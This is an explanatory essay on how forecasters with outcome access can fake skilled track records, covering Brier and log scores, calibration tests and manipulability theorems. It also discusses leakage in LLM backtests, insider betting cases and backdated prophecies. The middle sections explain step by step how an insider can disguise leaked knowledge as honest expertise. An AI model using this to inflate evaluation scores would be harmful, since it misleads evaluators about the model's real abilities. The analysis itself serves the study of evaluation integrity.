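# Manipulation of forecasting track records by forecasters who can see the outcomes

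## How forecasting records are scored and what it means to see the outcome

A forecaster's track record consists of their past forecasts and the outcomes. Clients, employers and researchers treat it as evidence of skill, usually with the unstated assumption that the forecaster had no information about the outcome when making each forecast.

Suppose two advisers forecast the probability that a regulator will approve each of the same forty mergers over three years, and their records are identical and excellent. One adviser reads the filings and the regulator's earlier decisions. The other has a cousin at the regulator who tells him each decision the evening before the regulator publishes it. To avoid attracting attention, he makes his probabilities less extreme and occasionally gets one wrong on purpose. A client then asks both advisers about a merger that a foreign regulator will decide. Only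 the first adviser's record gives the client some reason to listen, because the second adviser's record depended on his cousin, who doesn't work for the foreign regulator.

The second adviser had outcome access, which is any information about the result that a forecaster has but the evaluator assumes the forecaster lacks. His honest forecasts are the ones he would have made using only permitted information, and nobody has seen them. Skill is the accuracy of honest forecasts, so outcome access improves a forecaster's recorded forecasts without changing his skill.

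In an alleged case of this kind, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, accuses a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, of using confidential company information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, a site where users bet on public events (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). To outsiders, the owner of his account, "AlphaRaccoon", would have seemed very good at predicting search trends. The charge remains unproven, and his lawyers moved to dismiss it in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

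### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a question with a checkable answer. The question resolves when someone settles the answer, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The two most common formulas for comparing a forecast with its outcome are the Brier score and the logarithmic score, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives both. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is the outcome. The logarithmic score is −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. An evaluator averages either score over all questions, and lower is better. The forecasting platforms Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use the Brier score and the logarithmic score, respectively.

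Here are five merger forecasts, scored by hand with natural logarithms.

| Merger | Forecast of approval | Approved? | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | 0.105 |
| B | 70% | yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | 0.357 |
| C | 60% | no | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | 0.916 |
| D | 20% | no | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | 0.223 |
| E | 80% | yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | 0.223 |
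| Average | | | 0.108 | 0.365 |

Someone who answers 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.693, so this forecaster did well. Merger C accounts for two thirds of the total Brier penalty, so a tip about C alone would have greatly improved the average. Someone who had seen all five results could have scored zero.

The Brier score takes its name from Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, used a version that adds up the error on "rain" and on "no rain", so that it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out at twice the modern figure. He worried about forecasters who played the scoring system instead of analysing the weather, and he wanted a score that would not tempt them. His formula achieves this. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. The expected score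 is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, and the squared term is zero only when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by stating their real belief. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but a plain hit rate (the share of forecasts that fell on the right side of 50%) is not. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that this type of score cannot distinguish between two forecasts on the same side of the threshold, so 51% and 99% get the same score.

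Strict propriety discourages a forecaster from stating something he doesn't believe, but it gives no protection against a belief that came from looking at the answer. Brier's warning that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, fools nobody but himself applies to a forecaster who has to guess. For the adviser with the cousin, zeros and ones are the best possible forecasts, so the scoring rule gives him an incentive to report the leaked decision.

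### Why calibration is not enough

A calibrated forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Clients like this test because they can understand it and run it themselves. But it is a weak test, as *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows. Its example has ten days, five wet and five dry, in a climate where each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. One forecaster knows this and gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. Another knows the same but gives vaguer forecasts of 60% and 40%. A third says only 100% or 0%. The first three rows below come from the paper, with scores calculated from its ten days. The last two are added for comparison.

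| Forecaster | Calibrated? | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful (80% or 20%) | yes | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Coarse (60% or 40%) | yes | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Extreme (100% or 0%) | no | 0.20 | infinite |
| Always 50% | yes | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Saw the weather first | yes | 0 | 0 |

The coarse forecaster passes the calibration test despite discarding most of the available information. The extreme forecaster fails that test but still gets a better Brier score than the coarse one. Under the logarithmic score, however, the extreme forecaster receives an infinite penalty because it rained on a day given a 0% chance of rain, and later successes cannot offset that penalty. Two strictly proper rules can thus rank the same imperfect forecasters differently. Waghmare and Ziegel regard this as unavoidable and conclude that the evaluator has to choose the rule that suits the decision at hand.

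A forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of an event is calibrated but nearly useless. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) mentions this, along with Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra's 1998 proof that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can reach almost perfect calibration by randomising the forecasts in a suitable way. Brier had already written that to judge usefulness, one must also know how often the forecaster gives forecasts near 0% or 100%, because these help most when they are right.

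A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative, so evaluators usually look for forecasters who are both calibrated and bold, meaning that they give probabilities close to 0% or 100%. A forecaster who has seen the results can easily be both, so this test does not rule out outcome access.

### Why clients rely on records, and when access misleads them

People who hire forecasters care about past scores because they are supposed to predict future ones, and there is decent evidence that they do. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed a geopolitical tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events over two years, and found that accuracy was partly a lasting skill. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, call past accuracy the best predictor of future accuracy. A good record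 also brings rewards. Marinovic and colleagues note that Alan Greenspan ran an economic forecasting firm for most of his career before he joined the Federal Reserve.

A forecaster's past scores are a good guide to future ones if whatever produced them will also apply to the new questions. General knowledge and careful reasoning usually help across many kinds of questions, but inside information from a cousin at a regulator helps mainly with questions about that regulator. So a record built on such access misleads a client most directly when the forecaster will lack that access in the cases the client cares about, which are often the hard and novel cases people want an adviser for.

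An adviser's access to outcomes can mislead a client even where it lasts. The adviser may have obtained the information by theft or breach of duty. The client is then unknowingly relying on a source that an employer or a court may shut off at any moment, and may share in the legal trouble. Or the adviser may use easy successes to earn the client's trust and then exploit it with one large piece of bad advice, so that the accurate forecasts contribute to the harm. Economists have modelled this strategy as a game of reputation.

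A client might reply that an answer is an answer. If the adviser is right about the merger, why should it matter whether he read the filings or heard from his cousin? There is something to this. A person who looked at Polymarket in the small hours of 10 October 2025 to learn who would win the Nobel Peace Prize got a far better forecast after people with apparent inside knowledge had bet than before. Some platforms are also relaxed about late, well-informed bets. Manifold Markets, a site where users bet on questions that other users write, explains that in its fixed-payout markets a bettor's possible profit is set at the moment of the bet, so others who react to the news later do no damage. (For free-response markets, which pay out differently, the same guide tells authors to close betting before the answer is clear.)

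A leaked answer is enough for a client who needs only that answer and doesn't mind where it came from. But a client who uses the forecaster's record to decide whom to ask next time needs to know that the record reflects access. Even a client who is happy to buy access has to find out whether the source will still be in place and how much sooner than everyone else it delivers. Privileged information also doesn't always win. Metaculus cites work by the political scientist Philip Tetlock in which pooled forecasts beat professional intelligence analysts who had classified material. Such material seldom includes the outcome itself, so the comparison doesn't show that skill beats a leaked result, but a client who pays extra for inside sources in general may well be overpaying.

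### The dates that matter, and the routes of access

Whether a forecaster could have seen the outcome depends on timing, as the Nobel case shows. The Norwegian Nobel Institute's spokesman said that the committee held its last meeting on Monday, 6 October, and that the Institute never discloses when the committee decides (Proto Thema, 2025). El País' *El penúltimo escándalo que planea sobre el Nobel de la Paz* (2026) reports that the Polymarket odds for the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado rose from 3.7% at midnight before the announcement to 73.5% by 1:55, about nine hours before the committee named her. The table follows one bet placed at 1:55.

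| Date | What it marks | The bet on Machado |
|---|---|---|
| As-of date | the date whose information the forecast may use | 10 October, 1:55 (public information only) |
| Date of recording | when the forecast enters the record | 10 October, 1:55 |
| Outcome fixed | when the result can no longer change | 6 October at the latest |
| Outcome public | when anyone can learn the result | 10 October, about 11:00 |
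| Resolution date | when the platform settles the question | after the announcement |

In the simplest honest case, the dates follow the order in the table. The forecaster uses what people know and records the forecast before the outcome is decided. Here the committee had decided before the bet. That alone doesn't prove that a bettor did anything wrong, since an outsider who guessed at the winner on 9 October forecast as honestly as one who guessed in August. But once an outcome is fixed, insiders (people who know, fully or partly, an outcome that is not yet public) can know it completely, and they keep that advantage until publication.

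A forecaster who sees an outcome before it is published exploits this gap. Every date in the record is true, but the assumption about what the forecaster knew is false. The Nobel Institute said the betting made it certain that someone had illegally obtained the decision to award Machado the Peace Prize. A cyberattack was the most likely explanation, but MercoPress' *Betting spike ahead of Machado's Nobel Peace Prize* (2026) reports that the Institute could not establish how the information got out or who bought it. The Google allegations describe access that began before the outcome was final. According to the complaint, as summarised in CryptoPotato's *Google Engineer Accused of Turning Secret Search Data*, Spagnuolo looked at internal rankings on 15 October 2025 and the next day bet that Kendrick Lamar would be the year's most searched person. On 27 November he looked again, saw that the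 musician d4vd had moved ahead, and bet on him about three hours later, when the market gave him almost no chance. Google published the results on 4 December. If the complaint is right, the October rankings gave Spagnuolo partial knowledge, which was good enough to bet on but could still prove wrong. Advisers who hold client data, meaning information they have because they work for the person or firm they make predictions about, often have partial knowledge too.

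A cruder method is to write or edit a forecast after the result is public and pass it off as older, with a false or missing date. Forecasting platforms close questions partly to prevent a milder form of this. An early draft policy at Metaculus, since marked obsolete, advised question writers to close a question just before the "reality input" that decides it, because anyone still forecasting afterwards would collect "free" points. For a rocket launch at an unknown time, the draft proposed closing the question retroactively and discarding any forecasts entered after the launch process began. Such rules work against people who learn the result from the news, but not against people who know a committee's secret decision in the days before it is announced.

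An AI model can also gain access to the outcomes without anyone intending it. In a live test, the model's forecasts are recorded before the questions resolve. In a backtest, the outcomes are already known, and the evaluator asks the model to forecast as if from an earlier date, called the as-of date. This works only if no information from after that date reaches the model. Later information can come from the training data, which are said to contain nothing after a date called the training cutoff, or from a search tool that returns a page written after the as-of date. Such unintended access is called leakage, and it can also occur through the choice of questions.

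A forecaster who can cause the outcome poses a different problem, because they can know the result without seeing it. For example, the betting platform Kalshi banned three US political candidates for betting on their own races.

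## How seeing the outcome improves a record, and why the record alone cannot show it

Many forecasters who can see outcomes see only part of the answer. A forecaster's cousin at the regulator might say that the mood there has turned against a merger, or a language model might have read an article about an election's aftermath that doesn't name the winner. Such hints move a forecast part of the way from its honest value towards what happened. They improve the score by more than one might expect, and the record can look exactly like that of a skilled forecaster who had no hints.

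### What a partial leak is worth

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give a simple model of a partial leak. They wrote it for language models, but nothing in the algebra depends on that. Let h be the honest forecast, y the outcome (1 or 0) and w the extraction weight, a number from 0 to 1 that gives how far the leaked information moves the forecast. The recorded forecast is

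p = (1 − w)h + wy.

At w = 0 the leak has no effect, and at w = 1 the forecaster simply states the outcome. Subtracting y from both sides gives p − y = (1 − w)(h − y), so the leak multiplies the forecaster's error by 1 − w. The Brier score squares the error:

(p − y)² = (1 − w)²(h − y)².

The leak therefore removes a fraction 1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w) of the honest loss. Suppose a forecaster would honestly give a 30% chance to a merger that the regulator then approves.

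| Extraction weight w | Recorded forecast | Brier score | Share of the honest loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.397 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 0.240 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 86% | 0.020 | 96% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Under a squared-error score, moving a forecast halfway towards the known outcome removes three quarters of the penalty. Squaring penalises large errors disproportionately, so the first part of the move reduces the penalty more than the last. This suits an adviser who wants to hide his access to the outcome. If he would otherwise have said 30% and he knows the event happened, he can say 65% and get most of the benefit while appearing to have made a sensible call on an uncertain question.

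A leak reduces the loss on a single question by w(2 − w) times (h − y)², which is the loss the honest forecast would have incurred. Suppose the honest forecast of approval is 90%. If the regulator approves, the honest loss is 0.01, and a leak with w = 0.5 reduces it by 0.0075. If the regulator refuses, the honest loss is 0.81, and the same leak reduces it by 0.6075, 81 times as much. A calibrated forecaster who says 90% will be surprised only one time in ten, but those surprises account for nine tenths of the expected loss, and so for nine tenths of the expected reduction a leak can produce.

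A few well-placed hints can therefore greatly improve a long record. Suppose an adviser would honestly give each of 100 mergers a 90% chance of approval, and the regulator approves ninety and refuses ten. His average loss would be 0.09. If his cousin hints only at the ten refusals, and each hint has a weight of 0.5, he says 45% for those ten and his average loss falls by about two thirds, to about 0.03.

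In Zhang and Stadie's model, the damage from leakage is concentrated on questions where the crowd forecast (the aggregate probability of a forecasting platform or market) gave the actual outcome a low probability and the training data covered the event well. They conclude that an auditor should look for this pattern rather than an average rate of leakage. For a human adviser, the equivalent would be events that surprised the public but not the adviser's contacts. A forecaster can also beat the crowd on surprising events through good, honest judgement, so doing so gives an auditor a reason to look further but does not prove manipulation.

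The w(2 − w) law holds only for the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, the share of the loss that a leak removes also depends on the honest forecast. With w = 0.5, that share is 64% when the honest forecast for an event that happens was 30%, and 85% when it was 1%, so surprises matter even more. The model also leaves out misleading leaks, such as the early rankings behind the Google engineer's alleged bet on Kendrick Lamar. Such leaks pull a forecast away from the outcome, and over a long record they will cancel some of the gain from accurate ones.

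### A record that an insider can copy

Suppose an insider knows the outcomes of 100 unrelated questions, 50 of which resolve yes and 50 no. He could get a perfect score of zero, but that would look suspicious. So he gives 80% to 40 of the events that will happen and 10 of those that will not, and 20% to the rest.

| Forecast | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 10 | 80% |
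| 20% | 10 | 40 | 20% |

He is perfectly calibrated. His error is 0.2 on eighty questions and 0.8 on twenty, so his Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. His logarithmic score is 0.50. The truthful weather forecaster in Jain and Perchet's rain example, who knew only what today's weather implied about tomorrow, has the same scores.

The insider must still avoid a record that is too regular. An honest forecaster who gives 80% to each of fifty unrelated events will see about forty of them happen, typically give or take two or three, so someone who got exactly forty every year would look odd. The insider can avoid this by randomising. For each event he knows will happen, he says 80% with probability 0.8 and 20% with probability 0.2, and for each event he knows will not happen, he does the reverse. His totals then vary as an honest forecaster's would.

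The same trick works for copying any honest expert. Such an expert gets some information, states a forecast and waits for the outcome. Over many questions of the same kind, the forecasts and outcomes form pairs with a joint distribution, and probability theory allows two ways of writing it:

P(forecast) × P(outcome | forecast) = P(outcome) × P(forecast | outcome).

The honest expert makes each forecast before seeing the outcome. The insider sees the outcome first, then draws a forecast at random from the distribution that the expert's forecasts have when that outcome occurs. His pairs of forecast and outcome have the same distribution as the expert's, and if the questions are independent, so does his whole record. He then passes any test based only on forecasts and outcomes with the same probability as the expert, so no such test can tell the two apart.

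Suppose a calibrated expert on mergers gives a 95% chance of approval to 60 of every 100 deals, 70% to 30 and 20% to 10. Her calibration implies that the regulator approves 80 of every 100. An insider who wants to imitate her can use these figures.

| Forecast | How often the expert gives it | How often the insider gives it to a deal he knows will pass | How often the insider gives it to a deal he knows will fail |
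|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 71.25% | 15% |
| 70% | 30% | 26.25% | 45% |
| 20% | 10% | 2.5% | 40% |

The entries come from Bayes' rule. In every 100 deals, 80 pass. The expert gives 95% to 60 of the 100, and 57 of those 60 pass, so the expert gave 95% to 57 of the 80 deals that pass, or 71.25%.

The argument depends on the insider knowing each outcome when he records his forecast, and knowing what a good honest record looks like. He can easily learn the second, since forecasting platforms publish plenty of records. If he misjudges how often the regulator approves deals, he will be slightly miscalibrated, as many honest forecasters are.

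Whether the questions are independent matters more. Suppose one question asks about a ceasefire in January and another about a peace treaty in March. An honest expert who has noticed that both armies are exhausted will give both a high probability, so her January forecast is also evidence about March. An insider who learns each result the evening before publication cannot build that connection into his January forecast, because he doesn't yet know what will happen in March. A tester could in principle check whether the connection is missing. An insider who has the whole list of outcomes from the start can still reproduce it by drawing all his forecasts jointly from the distribution of the expert's forecasts conditional on that list. But he then needs to know how the expert's forecasts on different questions depend on one another, which is harder to learn from published records.

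The tester must also have nothing except the forecasts and outcomes. Dates, stakes, written reasoning and results on other topics can all expose an insider, and the statistical screens that researchers run on traders rely on some of them. Even knowing how predictable the questions were would help a great deal. Suppose an adviser calls forty mergers correctly in a row. The chance that the best honest forecaster would do this is about 1 in 7,500 if they could be only 80% sure of each call, but about two in three if they could be 99% sure. A tester who knows the industry may have a good idea which case applies, but that knowledge comes from outside the record. In a related result for language models, Zhang and Stadie prove that the forecasts and outcomes from a backtest are not enough to determine how much of the score came from leakage.

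A tester who knows roughly how well an honest forecaster could do can use the record to catch an insider whose scores are too good, but not one who is content to look like a very good expert. This limits what the insider can gain from any scheme that pays by score, because he has to settle for a Brier score of 0.16 when he could have had zero. It doesn't protect the people who rely on him afterwards. Suppose he loses his access, knows nothing about the next questions, and each is equally likely to resolve yes or no. The honest forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25. If he says 80% or 20% at random to keep looking like an expert, his expected score is 0.34, and his clients would do better to ignore him.

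### What a calibration test permits

The imitation argument applies only to an insider who knows the outcomes. An adviser with less information has fewer records to choose from, and Jain and Perchet identify exactly which ones when the client applies a calibration test. Their adviser knows the process that generates the outcomes and has his own interest in what the client does. The client follows the forecasts as long as they match the observed frequencies. For processes with a stable long-run pattern, Jain and Perchet prove that the adviser can pass with any distribution of forecasts that is a mean-preserving contraction of the truthful one, provided it uses finitely many different forecasts, and with no others.

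The rain example, where truthful forecasts of 80% and 20% are equally common and so average 50%, illustrates a mean-preserving contraction. The coarse forecaster can produce his forecasts of 60% and 40% by blurring the truthful ones. He announces 60% on two thirds of the 80% days and 40% on the rest, and reverses these proportions on the 20% days. Of the days on which he says 60%, two thirds are 80% days and one third are 20% days, so it rains on (2/3) × 80% + (1/3) × 20% = 60% of them. Blurring pulls his forecasts towards the middle (the contraction) but keeps their average at 50% (so it is mean-preserving), and he remains calibrated. The extreme forecaster moved his forecasts outwards, to 100% and 0%, and failed the test. Anyone can blur forecasts by discarding information, but sharpening them requires information that neither forecaster has.

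Someone who already knows whether it will rain would truthfully forecast only 100% or 0%. No forecasts are more spread out than these, so every calibrated set of forecasts with the right average is a contraction of them, which he can produce by giving the same forecast on a mix of wet and dry days. For example, he can forecast 80% on four wet days and one dry one. He can produce calibrated forecasts of 90% and 10% the same way, which the forecaster who knows only today's weather cannot. More generally, a better-informed adviser can produce a wider range of calibrated records, and the insider can match the record of any honest expert. An insider with partial knowledge can likewise match the record of someone less informed by giving the same forecast in cases he could tell apart.

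Jain and Perchet apply their result to a financial platform whose truthful forecasts of a rising market are always 5% or 95%. The platform earns more when its forecasts are vague, because users stay longer, but it also wants a reputation for precision. With suitable weights on these two aims, its best strategy is to announce 15% and 85%, which it does by swapping one forecast in nine. If reputation mattered enough, the platform would prefer to announce 0% and 100%, but it isn't well informed enough to do so and still pass the calibration test. A platform that had seen tomorrow's market data would face no such limit. The test restrains forecasters only to the extent that they lack information, so it is weakest against those who have seen the outcomes.

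In practice the test is also looser than the theorem suggests. Even honest forecasts don't exactly match the frequencies in a finite record, so any test has to tolerate some error. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, study how a self-interested adviser would use that tolerance. In their basic case, where the adviser's payoff depends only on the forecast and the client's response to it, the adviser does best by stating high probabilities a little too high and low ones a little too low, and staying accurate in between. A forecaster can therefore look somewhat bolder than his information justifies and still pass the test.

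Clients who learn from experience instead of using the formal test may do worse. Jain and Perchet consider a client who, after each type of forecast, tends to take whichever action has had the highest payoff in the past. In their example, the adviser uses two forecasts, "low" and "high", honestly for the first half of the game and then swaps them for the second half. Because the client's running totals still include the honest first half, the client keeps responding to the forecasts' old meanings for most of the second half. The adviser's average payoff is about 2.5, compared with 2 if he had to stay calibrated throughout.

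### Passing the test without knowing anything

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test by randomising his forecasts. The paper describes forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who chooses the weather to make the forecaster miscalibrated. If he follows a fixed rule, Nature can work out his next forecast, then make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. But when he randomises, she cannot know exactly what he will forecast, and he can be calibrated in the long run whatever she does.

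One way to do this requires only some bookkeeping, and the forecaster never has to look at the sky. He restricts himself to forecasts of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and records how often it has rained after each. Suppose he has said 40% ten times and it rained on five of those days, one too many. He has also said 50% ten times and it rained on four, one too few. He now tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%, weighting it if the two errors differ in size. If it rains, he has made the 40% tally worse if he said 40%, or the 50% tally better if he said 50%. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. On average the two effects nearly cancel, so his errors grow much more slowly than the number of days. He can always find a pair of neighbouring forecasts like this, unless one of his tallies is already exact, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% or more than 100% of days.

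*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a survey of the research that followed, includes a proof that shows why the result doesn't depend on one particular procedure. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first, including the odds it would use for any random choices. The forecaster could then calculate the chance of rain each day, round it and state it, and he would be calibrated. By the minimax theorem, which applies to games where one player's gain is the other's loss, the order of announcement makes no difference if both players may randomise. So the forecaster must also have a strategy that works when he doesn't know Nature's.

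A forecaster who uses this trick can still get a poor Brier score. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. Always saying 50% there is perfectly calibrated but gets a Brier score of 0.25, whereas naming the right days gets 0. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which is the loss that would remain if one replaced each forecast with the frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster gave it. Refinement measures how well he sorts wet days from dry ones. Foster and Hart therefore recommend the Brier score to people looking for expertise, because anyone can drive the calibration part to zero and the refinement part is the evidence of expertise.

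This is good advice against ignorance, but an insider's refinement is excellent. In the example with 100 questions, his calibration part is 0 and his refinement part is 0.16, the same as the honest forecaster's. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that, under any proper score, a forecaster who is better informed in a precise sense does better on refinement, the part that reflects how well his forecasts separate one kind of case from another. The result holds however he got his information, whether from a leaked result or a shrewd reading of the regulator's past decisions.

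A good Brier score doesn't always show that a forecaster knows the subject, because he may have copied someone who does. Foster and Hart (2026) discuss a simple procedure for outscoring another forecaster in *Proper Calibeating*. Each time she gives a forecast, the copier looks up how often the event has happened when she gave that forecast before, and states that frequency instead. Suppose she says 90% and 10% equally often, but the events happen 80% and 20% of the time. Her Brier score is 0.17. The copier soon settles on 80% and 20%, and his score approaches 0.16. He now has a better record than the expert, even though he needs her forecasts to make his own.

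A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also pass many tests that are stricter than ordinary calibration. Foster and Vohra's survey describes attempts to build such tests. A tester can check the forecasts separately on odd and even days. If the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet, a forecaster who always says 50% still passes, even though the previous two days always determine the next. The tester can then add a check for days that follow two dry ones, and so on. But a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass any list of such checks, even an infinite one, as long as the checks can be numbered one after another. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that the problem goes beyond calibration. If a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days and will very probably pass someone who states the true probabilities, a forecaster who knows the test but nothing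 about the weather can pass it with the same high probability. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because he can treat it as a random choice among tests and prepare for the mixture.

This result also applies to proper scores if the tester wants a simple pass or fail. To decide whether a score of 0.16 is good enough, she would have to know how predictable the weather is, which is what she hoped to learn from the forecaster. A careful insider can also avoid detection because the tester doesn't know how predictable the weather is.

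These theorems show what a strategic forecaster could do, but real pundits don't seem to forecast this way. The survey quotes Tetlock's findings on experts who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. A simple calibration test was enough to detect these errors, so it remains a useful filter for ordinary overconfidence, even though a forecaster who set out to beat it could.

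### A test that ignorance cannot manipulate

Sandroni's theorem has conditions, and dropping some of them makes a better test possible. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) does this by requiring more than forecasts. The expert, Bob, has to hand over a complete theory before any data arrive, a rule that gives the probability of rain after every possible history, including those that will never occur. The tester, Alice, then watches the weather and decides whether to reject the theory. A test is manipulable if Bob can choose his theory with some random device and be confident of passing whatever the weather does. Every test that reliably passes the truth but uses only the forecasts Bob's theory makes along the actual course of events is manipulable, so Alice also needs to use the theory's forecasts for histories that did not occur.

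In outline, her test starts with a list of reference sequences that covers every possible opening, for example all sequences of weather that eventually turn dry for good. When Bob hands over his theory, she works out how long the actual weather would have to match each reference sequence for the match to be very unlikely under the theory. She does this at increasing levels of strictness, and requires longer matches for later entries, so that the chances of matching the entries at level k add up to at most 1 in 2ᵏ. For example, if Bob's theory is that each day is a fair coin toss, and the first reference sequence is dry for ever, then eleven dry days at the start are a match at level 10, since their probability is 1 in 2,048. She rejects the theory if the weather produces a match at every level but is not one of the reference sequences.

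If Bob's theory is true, the chance of this is below 1 in 2ᵏ for every k, so it is zero. But suppose he knows nothing and picks a theory at random. For any reference sequence, some length of match is too long under nearly all the theories he might pick. So if the weather repeatedly matches the reference sequences for long enough, he will fail with almost any theory he picked. However he randomizes, there are sequences on which he is certain to fail, and in a topological sense these make up nearly all sequences.

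Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail the test, because a set can be large in the topological sense and still have a tiny probability. Alice also needs infinitely many observations for the basic version, though they give a variant that can reject a theory in finite time. They show how the test could be useful in a contract in which Alice pays Bob for his theory and fines him if it fails. An informed Bob accepts. An uninformed Bob declines if he judges the contract by its worst case, but might sign if he is more optimistic.

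The test screens out people who know too little, but it cannot screen out an insider, and neither can any other test that reliably passes the truth. Suppose Bob knows the entire sequence of weather in advance. He submits the theory that this exact sequence will occur with probability one. If the test rejected that theory when the sequence occurred, it would be certain to reject a true theory, which Alice designed it not to do. So Bob passes.

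The other ways around Sandroni's theorem in Foster and Vohra's survey also fail to detect a forecaster who has seen the outcomes. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only if he can factor large numbers quickly, which computer scientists believe is infeasible. The data in this test encode a number followed by its possible factors, and the forecaster has to give a high probability to correct factorisations when they appear. An insider can do this without factoring anything, because he has seen which digits come next.

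An insider's knowledge is harder to hide when his forecasts are compared with other people's. A test by the economists Feinberg and Stewart requires each forecaster to be calibrated even on the questions where a rival gave a particular forecast. Suppose an honest rival says 80% or 20%, and an insider hides his knowledge by saying 90% or 10% at random, ignoring her forecasts, in proportions that make him calibrated overall. Where she says 80% and he says 10%, the event happens about 31% of the time, so he fails. But two honest experts with different sources of information would fail in the same way, since neither takes account of what the other knows. The insider can also avoid this failure by looking at her forecasts before he draws his own. And if he simply states the outcomes, he passes while she fails, so a client who chose between them by this test would hire the insider.

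Alice's demand for a complete theory on the first day does stop one kind of insider, the adviser whose cousin tells him each decision the evening before. On the first day, neither of them knows what the regulator will decide, so the adviser would have to forecast like everyone else. A sealed list of probabilities with the same deadline would work just as well, because the early deadline is what stops him.

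## Predictions written, edited or selected after the event

A deadline protects a forecasting record only if nobody can get around it after the result is known. A forecaster can wait for the result, then write a prediction and backdate it. He can also alter an old prediction that turned out badly, or publish only the predictions that came true. None of these methods requires secret information, because the result is already public.

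### Backdated predictions

Historians call a prophecy written after the event a *vaticinium ex eventu*, Latin for "prophecy from the event". The Babylonian Marduk Prophecy "foretells" three occasions when enemies carried off the god Marduk's statue, the last around 1160 BC, but one copy was found in a house in Assur whose contents date from 713 to 612 BC. The biblical Book of Daniel "foresees" events from Alexander the Great's conquests to the persecution under Antiochus IV in the 160s BC, and most modern scholars date the book to the second century BC. Such passages made the same text's predictions about the end of history, which nobody could check yet, more credible. An adviser can use a false track record in the same way to persuade clients to trust his next forecast.

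Historians exposed one forgery of this kind by noticing where its accuracy ends. In 1595 the Benedictine monk Arnold Wion published the Prophecy of the Popes, 112 short Latin mottos for successive popes from 1143 onwards, and attributed it to Saint Malachy, a twelfth-century archbishop of Armagh. The mottos fit closely up to about 1590. "Pig in a sieve", for example, stands for Urban III, whose family name, Crivelli, suggests a sieve and whose coat of arms included pigs. The later mottos fit poorly. "Rose of Umbria" stands for Clement XIII, who did not come from Umbria and had only briefly governed a town there. The Spanish monk Benito Feijóo argued in the eighteenth century that the author must have written at about the time of publication, because the mottos were so accurate up to then and so inaccurate afterwards.

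The argument compares possible dates of writing. Suppose a motto has a 95% chance of obviously fitting its pope if the author already knew who he was, and a 20% chance if the author was guessing. Suppose also that every motto fits obviously up to one point in the list and none does after it. Dating the list one pope too early means treating one obvious fit as a lucky guess, which makes the list 0.95/0.20, or nearly five, times less probable. Dating it one pope too late means the author knew the answer and still missed, which makes the list 0.80/0.05 = 16 times less probable. An error of three popes too early or two too late makes the list more than 100 times less probable. A clean break therefore fixes the date to within a few popes, even if the two percentages are only rough guesses.

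Outside evidence can narrow the date further. Some early writers suspected that supporters of Cardinal Girolamo Simoncelli, a candidate in the conclave of 1590, wrote the list, because the motto for the next pope was "From the old city" and he came from Orvieto, whose Latin name means "old city". But in a letter of 1587, another cardinal's entourage was already claiming the preceding motto for him. Lorenzo Comensoli Antonini therefore puts the break one pope earlier than usual, after Sixtus V, who became pope in 1585. If he is right, the list dates from between 1585 and 1587. The mottos also seem to repeat mistakes from Onofrio Panvinio's 1557 history of the popes.

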